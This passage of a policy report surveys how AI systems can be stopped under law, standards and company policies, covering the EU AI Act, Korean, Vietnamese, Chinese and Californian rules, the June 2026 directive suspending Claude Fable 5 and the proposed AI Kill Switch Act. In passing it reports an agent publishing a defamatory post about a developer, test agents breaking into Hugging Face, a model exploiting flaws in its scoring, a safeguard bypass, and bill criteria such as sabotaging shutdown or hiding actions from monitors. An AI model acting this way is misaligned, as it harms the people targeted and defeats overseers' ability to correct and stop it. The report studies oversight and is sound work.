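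matplotlib's gate had kept the code out, but there was no gate between the agent and its blog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In the account given in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator neither asked for the post nor read it before publication, and usually gave the agent only short messages such as "Respond how you want." Nobody has confirmed this independently, though Shambaugh finds it believable.

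If the account is true, limiting the agent to saving blog drafts would have delayed the attack until the operator looked at it. The operator might still not have stopped it, since the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. An operator who finds such a post interesting can approve it, or can turn off the approval requirement because the software runs on their own machine. The requirement therefore protects other people when an operator isn't paying attention, but not when the operator doesn't care. It would at least have made the operator answerable for releasing a post they had read.

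### Editorial review and Article 50(4)

Newspapers have long separated writing from publishing, and many do the same with AI output. In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat anything from a generative AI tool as unvetted source material and apply the agency's usual editorial standards to it. The British government's *AI Playbook* (2025) calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. If a chatbot answers too fast for anyone to review its replies, the public body has to test it fully before launch and check it regularly in use.

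The EU AI Act links human review to labelling. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, the duty falls away if two conditions are both met:

- The text has gone through human review or editorial control.
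- A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Article 50(4) therefore doesn't require a release gate. A city that publishes an AI-generated text about its new benefit rules can either label it or have someone review it first. A repayment notice to one claimant isn't published to inform the public, so the labelling duty doesn't cover it. The Act requires disclosure of deepfake images, audio and video even after editorial review, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical works. A label would have done little for the women in Grok's images, because the harm didn't depend on anyone believing the images were real.

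The exemption gives publishers a reason to review texts, but also to claim reviews that barely took place. The article sets no minimum review time and no test of whether reviewers find errors. A reviewer could approve a text in four seconds, removing the label but leaving the mistakes, and readers would have less warning than before.

The second condition gives some protection against this because somebody remains answerable. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI without checking the result, an outside company had supplied the supplement containing the list, and the newspaper said its newsroom had not approved it. Each had an opportunity to check, and a rule that names one responsible publisher makes it harder for all of them to assume that somebody else has checked.

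### Speed, free expression and private censorship

Release gates can also do harm by delaying outputs that people need. An underpaid claimant needs the correcting letter this week, and people may die if a city spends an hour reviewing each flood warning. These are good reasons not to have a person review every output, and the principle doesn't require it. People can approve templates in advance, review only the riskiest outputs, or let a tested program release the rest. Claude Code's business users who adopted the automated check completed about 25% more code changes, although the teams that chose it may have been faster anyway. Where delay is the greater danger, the office should say so and put more effort into sensors, templates and corrections.

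Another objection is that a gate restrains speech before anyone has heard it, which courts and civil libertarians in many countries regard as worse than punishing unlawful speech afterwards. People use AI to write letters to newspapers, translate pamphlets and draft complaints about officials. An AI company that controlled the gate could keep all of these from being published.

The release principle need not have this effect, because a person who reads an AI draft and posts it has already performed the separate act of release. The principle restricts only publication that no person has decided on. MJ Rathbun had instructions to champion free speech, but if nobody had read the post before it appeared, it is hard to say whose expression a gate would have suppressed. Readers may still have an interest in material that no person wrote or chose, but that interest seems weaker than an individual's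 interest in not being defamed, and a short delay for review would rarely defeat it.

Private censorship is a more serious worry, since somebody has to decide what a large platform releases. Reviewers also hold back harmless outputs. If they wrongly reject 3%, full review in the example above stops about 300 harmless outputs a day along with 40 harmful ones. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth stops about 29 harmless ones, so narrow review restricts less speech and also saves money. But a ranking program might class criticism of the platform's owner as risky, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. The South Africa episode shows that whoever controls a chatbot's instructions can also use them to push a political message.

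A platform can limit this power by holding only narrow categories of output, such as sexual images of real people, and by giving the user a reason, a deadline for the decision and an appeal to someone else. It can also publish how many outputs it held and how many of those decisions it reversed. For lawful political text, it is usually better to return the draft to the user, who can then publish it under their own name.

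## What laws, standards and company policies require

An organisation can choose whether to adopt the controls described so far, unless a law requires them. As of December 2026, few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system that is already running. The stop requirement in the most detailed of these laws, the EU AI Act, will not apply before December 2027. Many more texts only recommend this ability.

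### How controllability entered AI principles

In July 2017 a group of experts convened by Japan's communications ministry published non-binding draft guidelines for AI research and development, meant for international discussion. Under one of the nine principles, developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". The comments on this principle mention shutting a system down, cutting it off from networks and repairing it.

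Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 sets of AI principles in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and found the theme "human control of technology" in 69% of them. The theme also covered human review of decisions and the right to opt out of automated ones, so fewer than 69% may have asked for a way to stop a system.

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems must be "governable". This includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". In Principle 1.4(b), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) now asks for mechanisms to ensure that harmful or misbehaving systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". This covers override as well as shutdown, but the OECD asks for these mechanisms only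 "as appropriate", which leaves each government to decide when that is.

None of these principles specifies who must build the stop mechanism, who must use it, or by what date. A law must specify such details before anyone can enforce it.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act was adopted in 2024, and its main control duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses claims for public benefits or screens job applicants. The provider is the organisation that develops such a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a contractor built the notice agent, the contractor would be the provider and the benefits office would be the deployer.

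Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Under Article 14(4)(d), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. To comply, the provider must also meet Article 14(4)(e), which requires that the overseer be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

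The Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a provider has some room to decide how elaborate the stop should be. The Act comes closest to addressing corrigibility in its recitals, which explain the Act but are not binding. They call for built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

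Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An office that complied would have to give its overseers the power to correct the mistakes they saw, which the licensing clerk did not have.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use. It must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that checks products on sale). After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately. If it cannot reach the provider, the deployer must follow the incident-reporting rules that apply to providers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*).

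An office could comply with the duty to suspend use without stopping the system, by ignoring every decision the agent produces while the agent keeps running on the contractor's server. Article 20 requires more of providers, who must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system, as appropriate, if they have reason to think it breaches the Act.

### What public authorities can do under the AI Act

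Market surveillance authorities can act under three articles, depending on what is wrong with the system:

- Under Article 79, if a system presents a risk and breaches the Act, the authority requires the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it. The operator gets at most 15 working days. If it does too little in that time, the authority can restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system itself.
- Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority requires the operator to remove the risk and may set a deadline.
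- Under Article 83, if a provider fails to supply something formal, such as the safety marking or the technical documentation, and does not put this right, the authority can restrict or ban the system or have it recalled.

Article 83 applies indirectly to the stop button. The technical documentation must assess the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, so a provider could lose access to the market for never having written this assessment.

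Perez stresses that none of these articles lets a public authority use the stop button; only the deployer's overseer can. An authority can still stop a running system, though more slowly, through a recall, which the Act defines to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use. According to the recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Article 79 procedure applies only to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk.

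A separate rule covers general-purpose models, which developers train for many different uses. Under Article 93(1)(c), the European Commission can ask the provider of such a model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only binding rule in Perez's survey that applies to the model underlying an AI system. It would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

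### New dates and a new ban

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Powers of market surveillance authorities (Articles 79 to 83) and the Commission's power over general-purpose models (Article 93) | 2 August 2026 |
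| Articles 14, 20 and 26 for listed high-risk uses, such as benefits and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| The high-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The last row matters most to a benefits office. If its system is in service before 2 December 2027 and the design stays the same, neither the office nor its contractor has to comply with Article 14 until August 2030. For older systems that are not intended for public authorities, the duties apply only after a significant change in design. The cutoff depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, so a company could buy an old design in 2029 and still be exempt.

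The same regulation took machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. It can also limit how Article 14 and other duties apply to further products if those products' own safety laws protect people equally well.

The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising a provider that builds both a general-purpose model and the system based on it. The office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms. A national authority that suspects such a provider of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The office can fine the provider and add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, which gives the provider a strong incentive to obey an order but does not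 make the office issue the order sooner.

Since 2 December 2026, providers have been banned from marketing AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not market a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the law's recitals include training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and restricting its use. Deployers are also banned from using any AI system to make such material.

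The ban goes further than labelling because it aims to prevent the images from being made. It could have applied to part of what Grok produced in the winter of 2025–26. But it covers only images of adults that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so many of the pictures of women in swimwear or underwear that researchers counted as sexualised would probably fall outside it. The ban lets providers choose their safeguards, so it doesn't require a release gate.

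### Binding rules in Asia and California

Outside the EU, Perez found binding stop provisions in six laws and sets of regulations:

| Law | Who must do what | When | What the stop reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, users and providers must activate an emergency shutdown if the head of a central government agency requests it, unless they have good cause to refuse | When necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The running system |
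| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | An AI business must end or correct a violation if the science minister orders it | After an investigation finds a breach of the Act | The service, if the business can comply only by stopping it |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension or recall | After a serious incident | The running system and its availability on the market |
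| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content and remove it; regulators can suspend the service | When a provider discovers such content; suspension follows if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious | The output, then the service |
| China, measures on human-like services of 2026 | Providers must limit functions or stop the service, and keep records; regulators can order the service to stop | When a provider discovers a major security threat; an order follows if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious | The service |
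| California, AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | A provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system | When the provider knows that the licensee has disabled the system's ability to mark content as AI-generated | One licensee's use |

South Korea's emergency shutdown power, which dates from 2020, comes closest to the popular idea of a government kill switch. However, the science minister can recommend that companies build a shutdown function but can't require it. A company that never built one might be unable to carry out a valid request, and could perhaps argue that this is good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and no institution exists to coordinate its use.

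The newer Korean act, in force since January 2026, requires AI businesses to manage risks and respond to accidents, and requires providers of high-impact AI to assign people to oversee it. These duties are hard to carry out without a way to stop the system, but the act does not require one. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision on funding research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more completely than any other national instrument in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires the developer and provider to act, and the authority can use its own power without waiting for them to fail. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. Systems that were already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authority can have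 a system suspended or shut down if it finds a risk of serious harm. This transitional rule is stricter than Article 12 in one respect, because it does not require a serious incident to have occurred.

The Chinese rules, by contrast, are mainly meant to control information. The 2023 measures list "model optimization training" as a way for providers to correct illegal output. Because retraining is slow, the duty to stop generation and transmission promptly is the main limit on such output in the short term. Regulators normally suspend a service only after issuing a warning, circulating criticism or setting a deadline for corrections.

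The 2026 measures cover AI services that interact with people in a human-like way and, unusually, regulate the end of a service as well as its operation. Providers must plan for the security of a shutdown and notify users before the service ends. They must also end a conversation promptly if the user asks to leave, though this stops the service only for that user. Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, which would hardly deter a large company, so the threat of losing the service probably matters more.

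California's rule, in force since August 2026, is narrow because a missing disclosure triggers it, regardless of how dangerous the system is, and every other licensee can continue to run the system. Government lawyers can sue to enforce the rule against a licensee that keeps using the system.

Other American state laws mostly require reports and disclosures. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. These incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt such a model. Twelve states have passed laws requiring companion chatbots to disclose that they are machines and to refer users who express suicidal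 thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid statements meant to discourage a user from taking a break. None of the twelve states requires the operator to end the conversation.

### Standards and voluntary commitments

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no legal force but gives clearer instructions than several of these laws. Under item Manage 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms "in place and applied" to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system if its performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign responsibility for doing so.

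ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI, requires less. Its guidance mentions a plan for rolling back to an earlier version, support for turning features off, and instructions that tell users when and how to override the system. It also suggests giving people authority to override decisions. These are all things for an organisation to consider, so it could follow the standard without being able to stop its system. The separate ISO/IEC specification on controllability covers the design of such controls in more detail, but it is voluntary.

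In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which added preventing loss of control to its principles. The committee's ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026, TC260-005, apply this principle. According to the official interpretation that Perez used, everyone should maintain human control, and service providers should set up emergency intervention mechanisms. An older committee document, TC260-003, is the basis for assessing generative AI services when companies register them. It provides for suspending service only to users who enter unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

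The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. A company that signs the code promises to withhold a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it if necessary. The company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. The code still has some legal weight, because the Commission must take such promises into account when it sets a fine.

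In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, leading developers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds defined in advance. This would prevent some dangerous models from ever running, but the promise doesn't cover what a company should do when a model that passed its tests later behaves dangerously.

### What the AI companies have promised

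The developers' own safety frameworks leave the same question open. Perez examined the versions in use in October 2026 and found no duty to halt a model that is already running in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, describes three scenarios that differ in what competitors are doing. In two of them, the company commits to delay development and deployment "as needed".
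- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, requires the company to judge before an external release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company withholds the release.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level, called Critical, until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Against a misaligned model it relies on containment, such as restricted permissions.

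The frameworks focus on decisions before release, when a developer can still test a model without exposing the public to it. That is a sensible place to start, because a company that keeps a dangerous model unreleased won't have to stop it once the public is using it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a rule about external release could not have stopped them.

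Companies have stopped more than their frameworks require. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. It paused all internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved it to isolated test environments, while development continued. In the same month Anthropic disclosed two decisions that it had not made public at the time. In February it had rolled back part of a model's training after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored, and in April it had frozen some of its training environments.

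These cases are evidence that the companies can and sometimes will interrupt their own work. Outsiders can't rely on them much, because each company decides for itself whether to stop.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, requires developers to design systems, "when possible", so that the people responsible for oversight can understand when and how to override or interrupt them after deployment. Developers must also describe how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every user, but the standard doesn't require them to build an off switch. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for its purpose, developers can discontinue it, fix it or stop advertising it for that purpose.

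### Perez's count of 40 instruments

Perez's survey covers 40 laws, standards, international agreements and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, namely the AI Act and the six in the table above. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation: the AI Act, South Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law.

The result depends on what Perez counts. A provision qualifies if it does one of the following:

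- It gives an authority the power to order that a system or service be interrupted.
- It obliges a private party to interrupt one.
- It requires that a system be built so that someone can interrupt it.

An order to end a violation also qualifies if a company might have to stop its service to comply, so South Korea's newer act is among the seven. Measures against a single user, reporting duties and general penalties don't count. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities in which people now use AI, such as driving or hiring, and laws that only ban certain outputs, such as deepfakes.

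These exclusions understate how much law applies to some systems. Texas, for example, can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe automated vehicle, but does so under its transport code. Two earlier sets of Chinese rules, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, also include suspension powers. Perez excludes them because each governs a particular application, although human-like chat services, which are included, could also be described as a particular application.

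The share of instruments with a binding stop requirement also depends on which instruments are counted. Twelve of the 40 are technical standards, company frameworks or other voluntary commitments, which one would hardly expect to impose a binding duty. Another 13 are the chatbot statutes from the twelve states, which are so similar that Perez lists them in a single row. Excluding the first group and counting the chatbot statutes as one raises the share from 7 in 40 to 7 in 16. The finding that only three apply to a running system does not depend on the denominator, and it matters more to anyone who has to stop such a system.

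### Grading the rules from one to five

A yes-or-no count treats a vague power and a detailed procedure alike. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose a finer measure. They score a country's official AI rules and guidance together, on many separate questions. One of these is how well the rules provide for overriding and deactivating AI systems:

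1. The rules don't mention override, intervention or deactivation.
2. They mention such mechanisms without defining them clearly.
3. They define mechanisms for some critical situations, but cover override and deactivation incompletely or make them hard to use.
4. They define clear and reasonably accessible mechanisms for both, including emergency shutdown, in most critical situations.
5. They define robust, well-documented and easily accessible mechanisms for both in all relevant situations.

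Prabhakar and colleagues leave the scoring of countries to future work. South Korea's emergency shutdown law would probably earn a 3 on its own, since it covers only imminent physical harm and does not address override. The AI Act includes both override and a stop, and could earn a 3 or a 4 depending on whether an evaluator counts a duty to provide a stop button as a clearly defined mechanism.

The framework scores legal force separately, which prevents the common mistake of assuming that a country with a strong AI law also has a strong rule on stopping AI. Prabhakar and colleagues would give Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance a 2 for legal force and South Korea's AI act the top mark, because the act is binding legislation with broad scope. Yet the Korean act doesn't require a shutdown function.

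Anyone interested in controllability should look at the individual score, because the total hides it. With the default weights, override and deactivation account for a quarter of one criterion, which is a fifth of one category, which is a fifth of the total:

1/4 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/100

Moving a country from 1 to 5 on this question would therefore raise its overall score by only 0.04 points. The scale also measures written rules, so a country could earn a 5 even if no office had ever tested its stop button.

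### A benefits system that issues wrong refusals

Suppose a city's benefits office has used an AI system to assess claims since 2025. In December 2026, employers change the format of their payroll data, and the system begins to misread part-time wages. As a result, it refuses claims from 200 eligible people every working day.

If the city is in the EU, the AI Act does not yet help the claimants much. The duties to provide a stop button and to suspend a risky system don't apply to this office until August 2030, unless the provider significantly changes the design after the start of December 2027. Authorities already have market surveillance powers, but they would have a weak basis for using them here because the rules that classify a benefits system as high-risk don't apply yet. The claimants would have to rely on older legal remedies, such as an ordinary appeal or the right to human intervention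 under the GDPR.

Once the duties apply, the office itself would have to ensure that an officer can reverse each wrong refusal and that the overseer can halt the system. As soon as the office has reason to think that the refusals threaten people's fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. If it suspends use on the second day, the system will have wrongly refused at most 400 people.

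If the benefits office does nothing, the national authority has to find the problem, evaluate the system and set a deadline. A deadline of 15 working days would allow another 3,000 wrong refusals. If the contractor also developed the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the contractor, and the national authority could wait four months to learn whether the AI Office intended to act. The national authority could still deal with the benefits office directly, because the benefits office is a separate deployer. None of the provisions described here for stopping a system requires the benefits office to reopen refusals it has already sent.

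In South Korea, an agency head could request an emergency shutdown only if the AI system's refusals put people in imminent danger of death or injury, for instance by cutting them off from medicine. Otherwise, the science minister could order the contractor to correct a violation. But a wrong refusal is not in itself a violation of the AI act, so investigators would have to find another violation, such as a lack of risk management.

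Vietnam's law would fit the case better. The office's system predates the law and would be in its 12-month transition, so the authority could have the system suspended if it found a risk of serious harm. After the transition, if the refusals amounted to a serious incident, the developer and provider would have to fix, suspend or recall the system themselves, and the office would have to report the refusals.

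The Chinese measures would probably not apply, since the 2023 rules cover generative services offered to the public and the 2026 rules cover human-like interaction. California's SB 942 would require a provider to cut off a licensee that had disabled the marking of AI-generated content, but a wrong refusal would not create that duty.

In most of these places, the claimants' best protection in December 2026 would be an office that had voluntarily followed advice such as NIST's. Such an office would already have a way to deactivate the system and a named person responsible for using it, so it could stop the refusals the day someone noticed them.

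## Who may order a shutdown, and on what grounds

Suppose the notice agent starts sending out letters with wrong demands on a Saturday night. A technician at the mailing company could cut it off in seconds but may have no right to hold back a customer's letters, while the head of the benefits office, who has that right, may not have the password. Laws often leave a similar gap between the authority to stop a system and the means to do it. South Korean agencies may request an emergency shutdown, but companies were never required to build a way to carry one out. The EU AI Act requires a stop button but gives no public authority the right to use it.

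Perez breaks the problem into four questions:

- What can people stop, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one?

Perez also criticises AI laws for neglecting what happens after a shutdown. This raises a fifth question, about when the system may restart and who decides.

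Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, and staff restart it once the steps are clear. The rules are harder to set for the notice agent. The claimant who receives a wrong demand is usually the first to know about it, but the office can't halt 5,000 letters whenever somebody disputes a debt. The office could let any officer pause the agent for an hour after three similar complaints, and require a manager to approve a longer pause.

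Most proposals for national shutdown powers are vague. Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers want kill switches even though it remains dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified.

### The June 2026 directive

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that this covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from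 everyone and left its other models running.

The government justified the directive by citing a demonstrated way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details and the only evidence was verbal. The company understood the bypass to be essentially a request that the model read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

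Anthropic complied but made several objections:

- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.
- Testers, among them the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.
- Every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so if a narrow gap were enough to recall a model, almost no new model could stay on the market.

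Anthropic wrote these objections within hours, about a product it was selling. The last objection is the hardest to dismiss, because it would hold even if this bypass were somewhat worse than the company believed. The government could have replied that the same gap matters more in a more capable model. But it published no such argument, so outsiders had little basis for judging the decision.

The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. After the government validated the fix, Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 on 30 June and made it available worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

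Perez's questions help to identify what went wrong. Anthropic could quickly stop both models for everyone but had no technical means of stopping them only for foreigners, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have narrowed the June shutdown, but they would require a developer to collect proof of nationality from millions of people.

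The directive is also unpublished, and its exact legal basis is unstated. A week earlier, the president had signed Executive Order 14,409, which directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. The section that sets up the scheme states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The government therefore used a trade power to do something that no American AI law provided for. That month, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest, after the government requested a delay without issuing an order.

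The two sides disagreed about whether a narrow bypass was enough evidence, and no independent body could hear both and decide within days. Anthropic knew its own test results, while the government may have had intelligence it couldn't share. No AI law set conditions for restoring access. The outcome was sensible, because access returned step by step after a test of the repair, but a less cooperative company or government could have left the models off for months.

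Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several lawmakers have tried to write such a statute.

### "Full shutdown" in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider that doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

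The bill thus dealt mainly with the technical question. It left the decision to shut down a model to the developer, and its definition did not cover copies outside the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The same day he signed SB 896, which, according to the Governor of California (2024), requires the state's emergency services office to expand its assessment of the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure.

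### The AI Kill Switch Act

According to Perez, the AI Kill Switch Act is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion days earlier, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

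Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the duties apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Each covered company would have to be able to do four things:

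- stop inference, which means running the model to produce outputs
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the technology down.

The Secretary could order any of these, or another proportionate measure, after a "covered incident". The bill recognises four kinds of incident, and none counts if it happens within structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
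- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

An emergency order would then work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred and issues the order.
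2. The company carries it out, preserves the model's weights and activity records, notifies users as far as practicable and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department checks this through an audit, inspection or other review, and reports to Congress.
4. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but has to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
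5. The company may also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A company that violates the emergency provisions risks a fine of up to $20 million a day. If it asks for reconsideration at the last moment, it could wait seven days for an answer, so refusing to comply until then could cost up to $140 million.

Three of the four kinds of incident that can justify a shutdown require no harm. An agent that altered a single safety setting without permission could be enough, which lets the Secretary act early but also makes it easy to find a pretext. However, an incident must already have occurred. The bill mentions "credible risk" only when it describes graduated measures, such as throttling, that the Secretary should consider requiring companies to prepare.

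The bill might not cover the intrusion that made it urgent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for structured testing applies. The government could answer that a test stops being structured once the agents are on another company's servers. The bill probably would not have covered the June bypass, because a demonstration in which a model finds a few known flaws does not fit any of the four kinds well. But the bill would not repeal the export-control powers, so the government could still have issued the same directive under them.

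A benefits office would not be a covered company, though the supplier of its model might be. An order to the supplier to stop inference could then halt the office's letters because of an incident on another continent. Under the bill, the Secretary is to consider this kind of disruption when writing the rules, but only where critical infrastructure is at risk.

The House leadership's plans for the bill are less clear than its text. The bill went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reports that in August Lieu called for it to pass by the end of the year. It had not become law by early October. In mid-November Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it among recent proposals, along with a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Kean. Any of the three that Congress has not passed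 by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### California's second attempt

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the order asked experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits. It did not itself require a shutoff.

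*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists four advisers: former White House digital chief Jason Goldman and professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They were to consider an emergency shutoff for frontier models and a requirement that companies let independent verifiers check their safety claims from the inside.

The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November include letting state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they deem dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This would go further than SB 1047, which left the decision to developers. The scope of the officials' power would depend heavily on the meaning of "dangerous", which a statute would have to define.

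These are only recommendations, and such a power would almost certainly need a new law. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign one. If California ordered a shutdown, a company could perhaps block connections from the state more easily than it could identify foreign nationals, but a dangerous agent would keep running everywhere else. If the company shut the model down completely, California's officials would have decided for every other state.

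The PAUSE Act, a much narrower California bill that did not become law, answered all five questions. If a user of a companion chatbot made a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying in that conversation. A human moderator would then have read the exchange and decided what should happen next, although the moderator would have worked for the operator.

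### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

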